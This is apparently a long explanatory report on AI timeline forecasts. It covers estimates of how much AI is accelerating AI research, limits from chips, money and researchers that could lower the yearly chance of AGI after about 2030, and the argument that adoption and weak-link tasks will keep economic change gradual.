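Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI doubles the pace of progress, it must be making researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

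Her argument starts from the fact that models improve for two reasons. Companies use more computing power to train them, and researchers find ways to get more out of that power. If the growth of computing power has not sped up, better software must supply all the extra progress. Let *s* be the share of earlier progress that came from software, and let *m* be how many times faster software must now improve for overall progress to double. Then

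*s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) = 2, so *m* = 1 + 1/*s*

Software must now improve three times as fast if it used to supply half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Software progress also depends on computing power, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important. Under that assumption, if computing power stays fixed, the pace of software progress varies as the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour.

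Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Hiring and growing computing power used to roughly offset this, but faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate. AI therefore has to supply more and more labour just to keep progress at its new pace. After several months, she thinks, total research labour is perhaps ten times what human researchers would provide without AI.

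Cotra uses "ten times the labour" to mean that it is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes outside, and could read, think and talk ten times as fast. A staff ten times as large would usually add less, because people have to divide up and coordinate the work.

The calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions. The table shows the labour needed before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, assuming that software used to supply half of all progress. The columns make different assumptions about how much software progress depends on labour rather than experiments, and the middle column uses Cotra's.

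| AI's effect on overall progress | 70% on labour | 50% on labour | 30% on labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 4.8 times the labour | 9 times | 39 times |
| 1.7 times as fast | 3.5 times | 5.8 times | 19 times |
| 1.3 times as fast | 2 times | 2.6 times | 4.8 times |

The top row uses METR's central figure and attributes all of the speed-up to AI. The bottom row uses the estimate for all developers and attributes 80% of the speed-up to AI. Under Cotra's assumption, the labour falls from nine times in the top row to less than three in the bottom row. The more progress depends on experiments, the more labour AI must already be supplying to explain a given speed-up. People who think experiments matter most can avoid this conclusion only by doubting that AI caused the speed-up.

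Reports from inside Anthropic support the higher figures. Cotra notes that its staff informally put the gain from their internal models at about twelvefold, which she finds surprisingly close to her own estimate. But people tend to be poor judges of how much a tool helps them. In an earlier survey that included some of its own staff, METR (2026) found that respondents typically thought AI had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. They put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR suspected that even these answers were too high.

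The amount of code produced is a more objective measure, though not a very good one. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the figure would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Under each standard economic model he tried, coding agents would have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and AI probably writes longer code than people do.

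In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold gain very unlikely, and said that believing in one would radically shorten its author's timelines. Its strict definition required Anthropic to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without it. If Cotra's estimate is right, the gain went well beyond fourfold within seven months. That is possible, because Anthropic's internal models improved a great deal in that time, but the tenfold gain is inferred from benchmark scores and nobody has measured it.

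### Experiments and scale

Erdil expects a shortage of chips for experiments to hold research back. If so, adding more AI labour may soon stop helping, even if AI now supplies ten times the labour. METR's assessment only partly tests this idea.

Suppose extra labour shortens every part of a research project except the wait for experiments. If that wait takes up 90% of the project's time, research can never become more than about 1.1 times as fast, however many AI researchers there are. If it takes up 20%, the limit is five times as fast. The table compares these cases with Cotra's assumption, which sets no limit.

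| Research labour | Cotra's assumption | Waiting is 20% of the time | Waiting is 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times as fast | 3.6 times | 1.1 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 4.8 times | 1.1 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 5 times | 1.1 times |

If AI has made software progress two or three times as fast, waiting cannot take up 90% of research time. But with ten times the labour, Cotra's assumption and a fivefold limit on the speedup give almost the same result, and they differ substantially only when labour has grown much further. Today's acceleration is therefore weak evidence about whether a shortage of chips will later constrain research.

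Davidson became more cautious about this within a week. In the first version of the piece, on 12 November, he wrote that the acceleration "rules out" strong bottleneck views that he had seen economists endorse. On such views, extra labour achieves little unless computing power also grows faster. By 18 November he said only that METR's findings counted against the most extreme view, and he noted that METR had guessed AI's part in the acceleration. He finds it more plausible that a shortage of computing power would limit research at several times today's pace.

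Some methods may also help large models but not small ones, so researchers might have to keep building larger models to discover and benefit from them. Davidson thinks software progress could be much slower if such methods are common and companies cannot keep scaling up. Adding thousands of AI researchers would not solve the problem, because they might never see these effects in small models.

METR found no sign of a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, which is some evidence against both objections. But METR was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several bottlenecks. A year is also short compared with the periods these forecasts cover. Companies are still buying chips quickly, so research could keep advancing next year even if computing power would eventually limit an explosion that relied on software alone.

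Erdil also worries about data, because he expects AI to need experience of the wider economy to gain new abilities. Christiano disagrees, arguing that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still become so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. METR's assessment is little help in settling this disagreement, because it mostly covers tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest for a company to create for itself.

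### A nearer date and a likelier explosion

Forecasters who agree that AI will automate AI research in 2027 can still disagree about what happens next. AI might improve itself faster and faster until it is superintelligent (an intelligence explosion), or it might speed up research by some amount and stay near that level. Davidson thinks METR's findings are relevant to both the date and the likelihood of an explosion, but not equally.

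He considers them strong evidence for an earlier date, because AI is already speeding up research more than he expected and is also improving faster than he expected. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasts, reached a similar date by extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does. Mowshowitz quotes his conclusion that Claude would be leading research inside the company by mid-2027, with something close to full automation plausible by the end of that year. This method assumes that AI will take over the last and hardest tasks as steadily as it did the earlier ones.

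Davidson thinks the evidence for an explosion is more modest. He has most revised his estimate of the link from better AI to more research labour, because two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have added far more labour than he would have predicted. He has only slightly revised his estimate of the link from labour to research effort, since computing power may still run short later. He also thinks research effort may produce better AI more readily than he had believed. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should revise this last link most, because they have to explain why ordinary research sped up so much, unless Anthropic sharply increased some other input, such as hiring or computing power for experiments.

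In the model, an earlier date means that AI reaches the point where research labour is proportional to *A* sooner than expected. An explosion also requires λ to be larger than β after that point. Even if λ is not larger, Davidson's first version put the gain from fully automating AI research at two to three times, which he thought was more than people could handle. He concluded that an explosion "could still go either way". Lifland and colleagues are more confident, and their methods include a simple model of Davidson's. That model gives superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that a software-only singularity happens, so it cannot be used as evidence that one will.

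Cotra takes the possibility of compounding more seriously. She expects AI to speed researchers up more as it improves, which would improve AI faster still, and she calculates that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She estimates how much labour AI supplies now, but the extrapolation also assumes that the next round of ideas will not be too much harder to find than the last.

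Forecasting panels have looked at this question less closely. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress would be to more than triple in speed if AI matched the best human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027. This is a better question than asking when AGI will arrive, because it separates the effect of automated research from when it happens. But if Davidson's estimate is right, progress might almost triple without any explosion, so a somewhat higher threshold would have distinguished an explosion from a smaller speedup more clearly. Eighteen people are also too few to represent forecasters in general.

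The survey by Grace and colleagues is only loosely relevant to the loop. Its respondents typically thought a dramatic speed-up was unlikely within two years of machines being able to do every task. Davidson's starting point is much earlier, since AI could automate AI research long before it could do a surgeon's job. Neither the survey's respondents nor LEAP's panellists had seen METR's assessment.

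Some of the difference arises because forecasts from Christiano and the AI Futures Project also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, whereas LEAP's dates include whatever chance its panellists saw of that happening. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect both the algorithms and their models from theft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises him as seeing a 50% chance of disaster if companies proceed as fast as they can. But Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, notes that Christiano stresses how uncertain the timing is. His one-in-three chance within a year leaves a two-in-three chance that superintelligence of that kind will not exist by November 2027, even if nobody slows down.

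## Fast before about 2030, or else much later

Unless AI takes over its own development in the next few years, the resources behind its progress will soon grow more slowly. Some forecasters therefore think AGI will come either soon or much later, which reverses the slow-then-fast order. Benjamin Todd makes this case in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. He defines AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people, and thinks it will more likely than not arrive by 2035. He considers anyone who puts the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10% clearly overconfident.

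### What a slowdown would do

Todd estimates that training compute, the computing power used to train a model, grows about fourfold a year, and that better methods make it about three times as effective each year. "Effective" compute, which combines both gains, therefore grows about twelvefold a year. It rose about 300,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and on current trends it could do so again by around 2028.

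Growth like this is very sensitive to the yearly rate. For example, computing power that grows fourfold a year rises 256-fold in four years, but at 1.5-fold a year the same rise takes almost fourteen years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives measured rates of fivefold a year since 2020 for the computing power used to train leading models, and 2.5-fold a year since 2024 for the total power of the AI chips sold each quarter.

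| Growth per year | Source of the rate | Rise in four years | Time to rise 256-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Measured, training of leading models | 625-fold | 3.4 years |
| 4-fold | Illustration | 256-fold | 4 years |
| 2.5-fold | Measured, newly sold chips | 39-fold | 6.1 years |
| 1.5-fold | Illustration, close to Todd's forecast from 2029 | 5-fold | 13.7 years |

Better methods would partly offset the slowdown in hardware. Effective compute that grows twelvefold a year rises 144-fold in two years. If hardware growth drops to 1.5-fold a year and methods keep improving threefold, the same rise takes a little over three years. But researchers test their ideas on the same chips, so methods would probably improve more slowly too. If they also slow to 1.5-fold a year, the rise takes about six years. These figures agree with Todd's estimates that two years' progress would take three to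 five years if computing slowed, and five to seven if the research workforce also stopped growing quickly.

### Where the growth runs out

Training compute has grown twice as fast as the supply of new chips, partly because companies have trained each model for longer and used a larger share of the world's chips. Neither trend can continue for long. Epoch AI finds that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year and will reach nine months by around 2027. Beyond that length, a company would usually do better to start training later. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

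Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If they started with a quarter and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's supply grew 2.5-fold a year, they would be using all of it within three years. Google and Meta want chips too, so the three companies will have to slow their growth before then.

Money may run short at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* calculates from company filings that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown by 70% a year, to nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. If that trend continued, spending would reach $770 billion in 2026 and $6.4 trillion in 2030. But the companies' cash from operations has grown by only about 23% a year, and Epoch AI projected that capital spending would overtake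 it around the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. Wiblin warned in January that raising money could become even harder by about 2032, when the next step up might be a single model costing $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train.

Financial analysts expect spending to level off at about $1.1 trillion a year from 2027 until 2030, according to the consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The measured 2.5-fold yearly growth in new computing power comes from 70% growth in spending multiplied by a 49% improvement in what a dollar of chips can do. If spending stays flat, new computing power will grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.5-fold a year.

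Todd gets almost the same rate from how fast factories can make chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes all the leading AI chips, and until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phones. AI chips now take about half of that capacity, so after one more doubling, their number can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories depend on lithography machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. Todd thinks that even at full capacity ASML might support only 20% more chips a year from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, computing power grows by a little over 50% a year.

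There are already signs of a shortage of computing power. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that the rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by half between December and July. Computing power had previously become about 30% cheaper each year. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that in May two Epoch AI researchers estimated that the supply of tokens, the units of text that models process, was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. Chip production also has constraints besides lithography. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* attributes the limit on AI chip output in 2025 to memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor.

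Electricity is probably a looser limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that by July 2026 the world's AI chips were drawing tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. Todd calculates that chip sales at their current level would take AI to at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would need 40%. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, and companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for it. Construction time is harder to reduce by spending more. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI argues that larger projects take longer, which makes it riskier to order the next one before the last has shown a return.

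The supply of researchers will also run short. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. At that pace it would have 30,000 in 2029 and 300,000 in 2033, and its competitors are hiring too. Todd thinks the research workforce can keep growing quickly until the end of the decade, but that its growth will probably slow in the early 2030s unless AI can do researchers' work by then.

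Progress would slow gradually because old chips keep working. Suppose sales of new computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year and that growth suddenly slows to 1.5-fold. If companies retire no chips, the total stock still grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third.

### Why the hazard rate would fall

Slower growth lowers the hazard rate if nobody knows how much more effective compute AGI requires. Suppose each further tenfold increase has a 15% chance of being enough, if the earlier ones were not. The hazard for a year is then

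*h* = 1 − 0.85^(log₁₀ *g*)

where *g* is how many times effective compute grows that year. At twelvefold growth, the hazard is 16%. It falls to 10% if hardware slows to 1.5-fold, and to less than 6% if methods slow to 1.5-fold as well. The world is looking for AGI just as hard in every case, but it gets through the possible requirements more slowly.

Todd's own probabilities fall less steeply at first. In 2025 he thought a transformation by around 2030 and a slowdown were about equally likely. He now gives 40% to transformative AI in the next few years, 30% to a medium path on which it comes before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including decades of a fairly normal world. He warns that these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next. If "the next few years" means up to the end of 2029, his average hazard is about 16% a year until then and 11% a year from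 2030 to 2035. So he no longer sees a sharp split between transformation by 2030 and transformation much later, and the large drop in his hazard comes after 2035.

Erdil also expects growth to slow, but he does not infer such a high early hazard from this. He thinks AGI probably needs far more computing power than the world will have in 2030, along with data from a changed economy. If so, the next few tenfold increases in computing power are unlikely to be enough, and a slowdown mostly delays AGI. Todd and Erdil therefore disagree about the 15% in the formula, and they cannot settle that with figures for chips and electricity.

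### The same median with different consequences

Two people can both have a median forecast of 2040 for AGI and still need to plan very differently. Suppose one thinks that AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has an 8% chance of arriving in each year through 2031 and a 3% chance in each year after that, while the other puts those chances at 2% and 6.4%.

| | Falling hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
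| Chance of AGI by the end of 2031 | 34% | 10% |
| Median date, as of the end of 2026 | 2040 | 2040 |
| Chance in 2032–2036, if not before | 14% | 28% |
| Median date, if no AGI by the end of 2031 | 2054 | 2042 |

If the hazard is falling, it makes sense to concentrate effort on the next five years. A student who wants to work on AI safety might take a job now instead of starting a five-year doctorate, because AGI would have a one-in-three chance of arriving before the doctorate was finished. A government would want emergency powers and safety tests ready soon, even if crude. If the hazard is rising, the doctorate looks better, and so does slower work on institutions that will matter in the late 2030s.

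They should also react differently if nothing happens by 2032. Someone who expects a falling hazard can then relax considerably, because their median will have moved fourteen years later. Someone who expects a rising hazard will have predicted the five quiet years and will think the dangerous period is only beginning.

### Could growth continue, or matter less?

People have predicted limits on AI spending that did not appear. Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the research firm Dell'Oro expected worldwide capital spending on data centres to pass $1 trillion this year. A year earlier, it had not expected that until 2029. Business Journal Daily reports that the firm now forecasts $1.7 trillion by 2030, which would mean growth of only about 14% a year. After such a large miss, neither this forecast nor the flat line in Vanguard's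 chart deserves much confidence.

Todd accepts that enough revenue could push back several of the limits. The leading AI companies' combined revenue is about $100 billion a year and has more than tripled annually. If that continues, it will reach about $10 trillion around 2030, enough to pay for very large training runs. TSMC has spent only $150 billion on factories and equipment in five years, so its customers could finance a much faster expansion. But Wiblin notes that the number of lithography machines in operation is growing by only about 20% a year even during the boom, which suggests that spending takes a long time to increase chip production. The limits could also come early, since a war over Taiwan would cut off most of the chip supply. In either case, the hazard would still fall, but at a different date.

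A more serious objection is that AI could do the research itself. In Todd's figures, hardware contributes fourfold growth a year and better methods threefold. If AI doubled the pace of research, methods would improve ninefold a year, since two years' progress would fit into one. Even if hardware grew only 1.5-fold, effective compute would then grow 13.5-fold a year, slightly faster than today's 12-fold. Wiblin worries that a company might replace all its researchers with AI and only double its pace, because experiments would still have to wait for chips. On this arithmetic, even doubling the pace would offset the slowdown, provided the company doubled today's pace and not one that a chip shortage had already reduced.

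Todd treats this as a race between automated research and the limits, to be decided around 2028–2032, and AI has been gaining ground. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated the trend in time horizons and projected that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, around when growth in computing was likely to start slowing. Todd's newer extrapolation reaches such tasks in 2028. If automated research wins, the falling hazard may never matter. If AGI has not arrived by 2033, that will be evidence that automated research was weaker than people hoped, which is another reason to expect a lower hazard after that.

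A new method could also make hardware less important. Todd counts a new source of progress, such as reasoning models, every year or two, and a more fundamental advance about once a decade. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI is falling thirteenfold a year, far faster than chips improve, so much of the fall must come from other sources, such as better software. If one researcher could find the missing method using a modest number of chips, the hazard would depend less on spending and might hardly fall after 2030.

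Much depends on whether small experiments can reveal such a method. In a guest essay for Epoch AI, Josephson calls this a crux in the debate over a software intelligence explosion. If the important advances show up only in very large models, they will become rarer as computing growth slows, and Todd's curve is about right. If small models are enough to reveal them, a breakthrough could come in any year. It might also have a larger effect after the slowdown than before it, because companies could immediately run the new method on all the chips they had already bought. At 1.5-fold growth a year, the world would have about eleven times as much AI computing power in 2035 as in 2029.

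## Gradual throughout because adoption and the slowest tasks set the pace

Chips, electricity and researchers limit how quickly AI itself improves, but proponents of the gradual view think most of the delay comes later, while people build products, learn to use them and reorganise their work. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and have continued it in a newsletter of the same name (2026). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. When people who expected superintelligence asked them to describe 2027, they said it would look much like 2025.

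### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, such as code editors with built-in AI. The last two stages are adoption, when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion. Rapid progress at one stage need not speed up the next. They cite a study that found 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

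People can also have access to a product long before they use it. In a September 2025 guide to their essay AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users tried them on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This supports their claim that products matter as much as models, but it also means a company can sometimes remove an obstacle to adoption with one update.

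The delays are longest where mistakes can cause serious harm. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors having already spotted the sepsis. Safety also slowed the development of self-driving cars. They improve through practice, as did AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess within hours by playing against itself. But developers could not put cars that drove badly on millions of roads at once, and the process took more than two decades.

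Kapoor and Narayanan add that much of what organisations know is unwritten, so AI developers may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm. Patel made almost the same observation about the biologist's slides, but he concluded that AI lacked an ability and expected rapid change once AI gained it. Kapoor and Narayanan think no single ability will remove the need for this separate learning.

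### Electric factories and the J-curve

Their main historical example is the electric factory, which the economic historian Paul David studied. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. A steam engine drove all of a factory's machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Owners who swapped the engine for an electric motor and kept the old layout gained little. The large gains came when they rebuilt factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them.

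Steam was also slow to raise productivity. The IMF (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that its effect in Britain became noticeable only after 1830, partly because the industries using it had been a small part of the economy.

These examples may exaggerate how long AI adoption will take. A factory owner had to wait until an old building was worth replacing, but an office can install new software overnight. The comparison is more convincing for training, management and law, which have not obviously become quicker to change since 1900.

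The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have explained why productivity statistics can be misleading during such a change. Suppose a firm takes ten of its 100 workers off their usual jobs for three years to redesign how it works, and its sales fall by 10%. The redesign is an investment, just as a new machine would be, but the statistics mostly don't count it, so productivity appears to have fallen. In the fourth year all 100 workers are back in their usual jobs and produce 20% more than they did originally. Measured output rises by a third, from 90% of its original level to 120%. The economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because a graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

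Steady progress inside firms could therefore look slow and then fast in national statistics. But a technology that never achieves much would also produce disappointing figures at first, so such figures are not evidence that a boom is coming. It is more useful to check whether firms are reorganising and whether those that started early are doing better.

### The weak-link formula

Even when a firm has reorganised, the tasks that AI cannot do may hold back the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation for tasks that resist automation applies to a single job too. If every step is essential, a share *s* of the work becomes almost free, and people spend the time they save on the rest, output rises by a factor of

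1 / (1 − *s*)

Automating the first half of the work only doubles output. Automating 90% raises it tenfold, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten again, to a hundred times the original level.

Economists call the remaining tasks weak links. The economist Michael Kremer took the idea partly from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold. The shuttle could not fly safely with a bad seal, however good its other parts were. Jones (2026) applies the same reasoning to computers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as one could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*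 (2026), US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a more general formula for the whole economy:

gain = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here *s* is the automated tasks' share of GDP, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, no substitution is possible. As σ approaches 1, substitution becomes so easy that making some tasks free would raise output without limit. The formula reduces to 1/(1 − *s*) when σ is one half, but Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which gives much smaller gains.

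| Share of work that becomes almost free | Simple formula, 1/(1 − *s*) | Jones and Tonetti's formula, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times the output | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 7.2 times |

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so making it all free would raise output by at most 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is one half or less. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work at no cost. They take that work to be a third of GDP and calculate that output would rise by only 18%.

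That figure holds everything else fixed, so it assumes that the people who used to do cognitive work add nothing to the rest of the economy. If they all took up the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of about 48%, even without any more machines. Many would do the new work less well, so the true gain is probably between the two figures. Jones and Tonetti's full simulation does let people move to other work.

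*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts to weak links. Another cause is disagreement about how much work AI will soon do. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and got 0.7 points. Over ten years, Acemoglu's figure would raise output by at most about 1%, and theirs by about 7%. Both estimates were made in the first half of 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, so they are a poor guide to what today's systems might do.

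### Gradual, or slow and then fast?

Whether the formula predicts gradual change depends on how quickly AI takes over the last tasks. If AI automates a fixed share of the original work every year, growth starts slowly and then explodes, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's example. But if it automates 5% of the remaining work each year, output grows by a steady 5.3% a year.

| Year | Output if AI automates 2% of the original work each year | Output if AI automates 5% of the remaining work each year |
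|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 times | 1.7 times |
| 25 | 2 times | 3.6 times |
| 40 | 5 times | 7.8 times |
| 45 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 49 | 50 times | 12 times |

By year 45 the two economies have automated the same amount, but one is about to grow explosively while the other is growing at its usual rate. In a third possible case, AI can never do the last 5% of the work, and output levels off at 20 times its original level unless people get better at that 5%.

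Jones and Tonetti's history of the US economy looks more like the steady path. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. By these figures, machines took over 1.6% to 1.9% of the remaining tasks each year in all three periods. If AI continues this pattern, growth should stay fairly steady. People who expect explosive growth have to explain why the last fifth of tasks will be automated faster than the earlier ones were. The usual explanation is that AGI would do nearly every task, whereas each earlier machine did a few.

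The estimates are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over those tasks in past decades, a measurement they call "heroic". Their main estimate is that machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

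They then simulate the future in a model where automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (Real incomes cannot be infinite, so the model is no longer useful at that point.) The faster simulation is too high from the start, with growth of 4.2% a year in 2020, about twice the usual US rate.

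In the slower simulation's central case, growth eventually heads towards 19% a year, though this takes well over a century. The results for the next 75 years are nearly the same whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them. So if Jones and Tonetti are right about the slow start, nobody alive today will learn much from growth figures about which of these will happen. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it expects automation much earlier than Jones considers.

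### More code than software

Programming is the best place to test these ideas because AI is good at it and developers' tools record their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts.

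Output per developer had nearly doubled by the tenth month. The announcement itself changed little. Developers produced about 12% more when they began using AI, and their output kept rising as they used it more. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by about 50%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. They could also reach a target for pull requests without producing better software.

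The gains were mostly in newer codebases, with barely any in old ones. Electric motors likewise helped most in factories designed for them. But the company needed ten months rather than forty years. Most firms will take longer, because this one had no limits on AI spending and its managers were enthusiastic. Still, it is hard to see why a willing software firm would need decades.

Code review became the weak point as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The company responded by automating review too, and within months AI was reviewing more changes than people were. Developers did not have to undo more changes than before, so there is no sign yet that quality fell, although some faults take years to appear.

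Across many firms, much of the extra code has not become extra software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers saved 40% more changes with automatic completion, 140% more when they also used interactive agents, and 180% more with agents that work on their own. But according to MIT Sloan's account of the study, projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Quartz (2026) describes a wider gap, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not rise.

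Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI and human effort is 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. For a rough calculation with σ at 0.25, suppose coding became 2.8 times as productive, nothing else improved, and nobody moved from coding to other steps. Releases would rise by 30% only if coding had made up about 57% of the cost of software. Even infinitely productive coding would then raise releases by only 33%, so better coding models could add almost nothing more.

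But other steps can improve, as the company with the overloaded reviewers found. If AI also takes over testing, design and release, the limit will rise. The flat use of apps is harder to fix because people have limited time to use them. Some of the extra software may still be valuable if it replaces worse software or runs inside a firm, where app marketplaces would not record it.

### Output, jobs and revenue

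In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan summarised the journalist Derek Thompson's account of the US economy. Growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted this, but Patel and Erdil had also predicted it for these years, and most people who expect an intelligence explosion think AI research will speed up before the economy does. So the figures are evidence against the view that there would be mass unemployment by now, but do little to distinguish the gradual view from the slow-then-fast view.

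AI companies' revenue suggests quicker adoption. The roughly $100 billion a year that Todd counts is only about a thousandth of world output, but if it keeps tripling every year for three more years, it will approach 3%, which would be hard to reconcile with diffusion over several decades. Revenue doesn't measure whether customers are already getting more done, and a firm in the early part of the J-curve might spend heavily on AI for years before its output rose. Still, firms that keep increasing their spending presumably expect to benefit, so their spending is stronger evidence of adoption than the number of people who have tried a chatbot.

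### An industry that need not wait

AI companies can avoid most of these delays. A company that trains a better model can immediately use it for its own research, without persuading customers or retraining a cautious workforce. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this is already happening. AI could therefore become superhuman at research while hospitals are still deciding whether to buy an earlier model.

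Jones and Tonetti's model cannot represent this possibility well. It includes automated research, but a single process automates research and the production of everything else, so AI research cannot be automated much sooner than nursing or construction. If an AI company can automate its own work first, the historical pace of automation may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will improve.

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better AI cannot remove obstacles outside it. Medical trials still take time, and air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology because institutions have failed to replace it. They admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, repeatedly improving its own design. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) repeated this qualification to a conference of AI researchers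 in July, but said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) listed the prospects for self-improvement among the things people need evidence about. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

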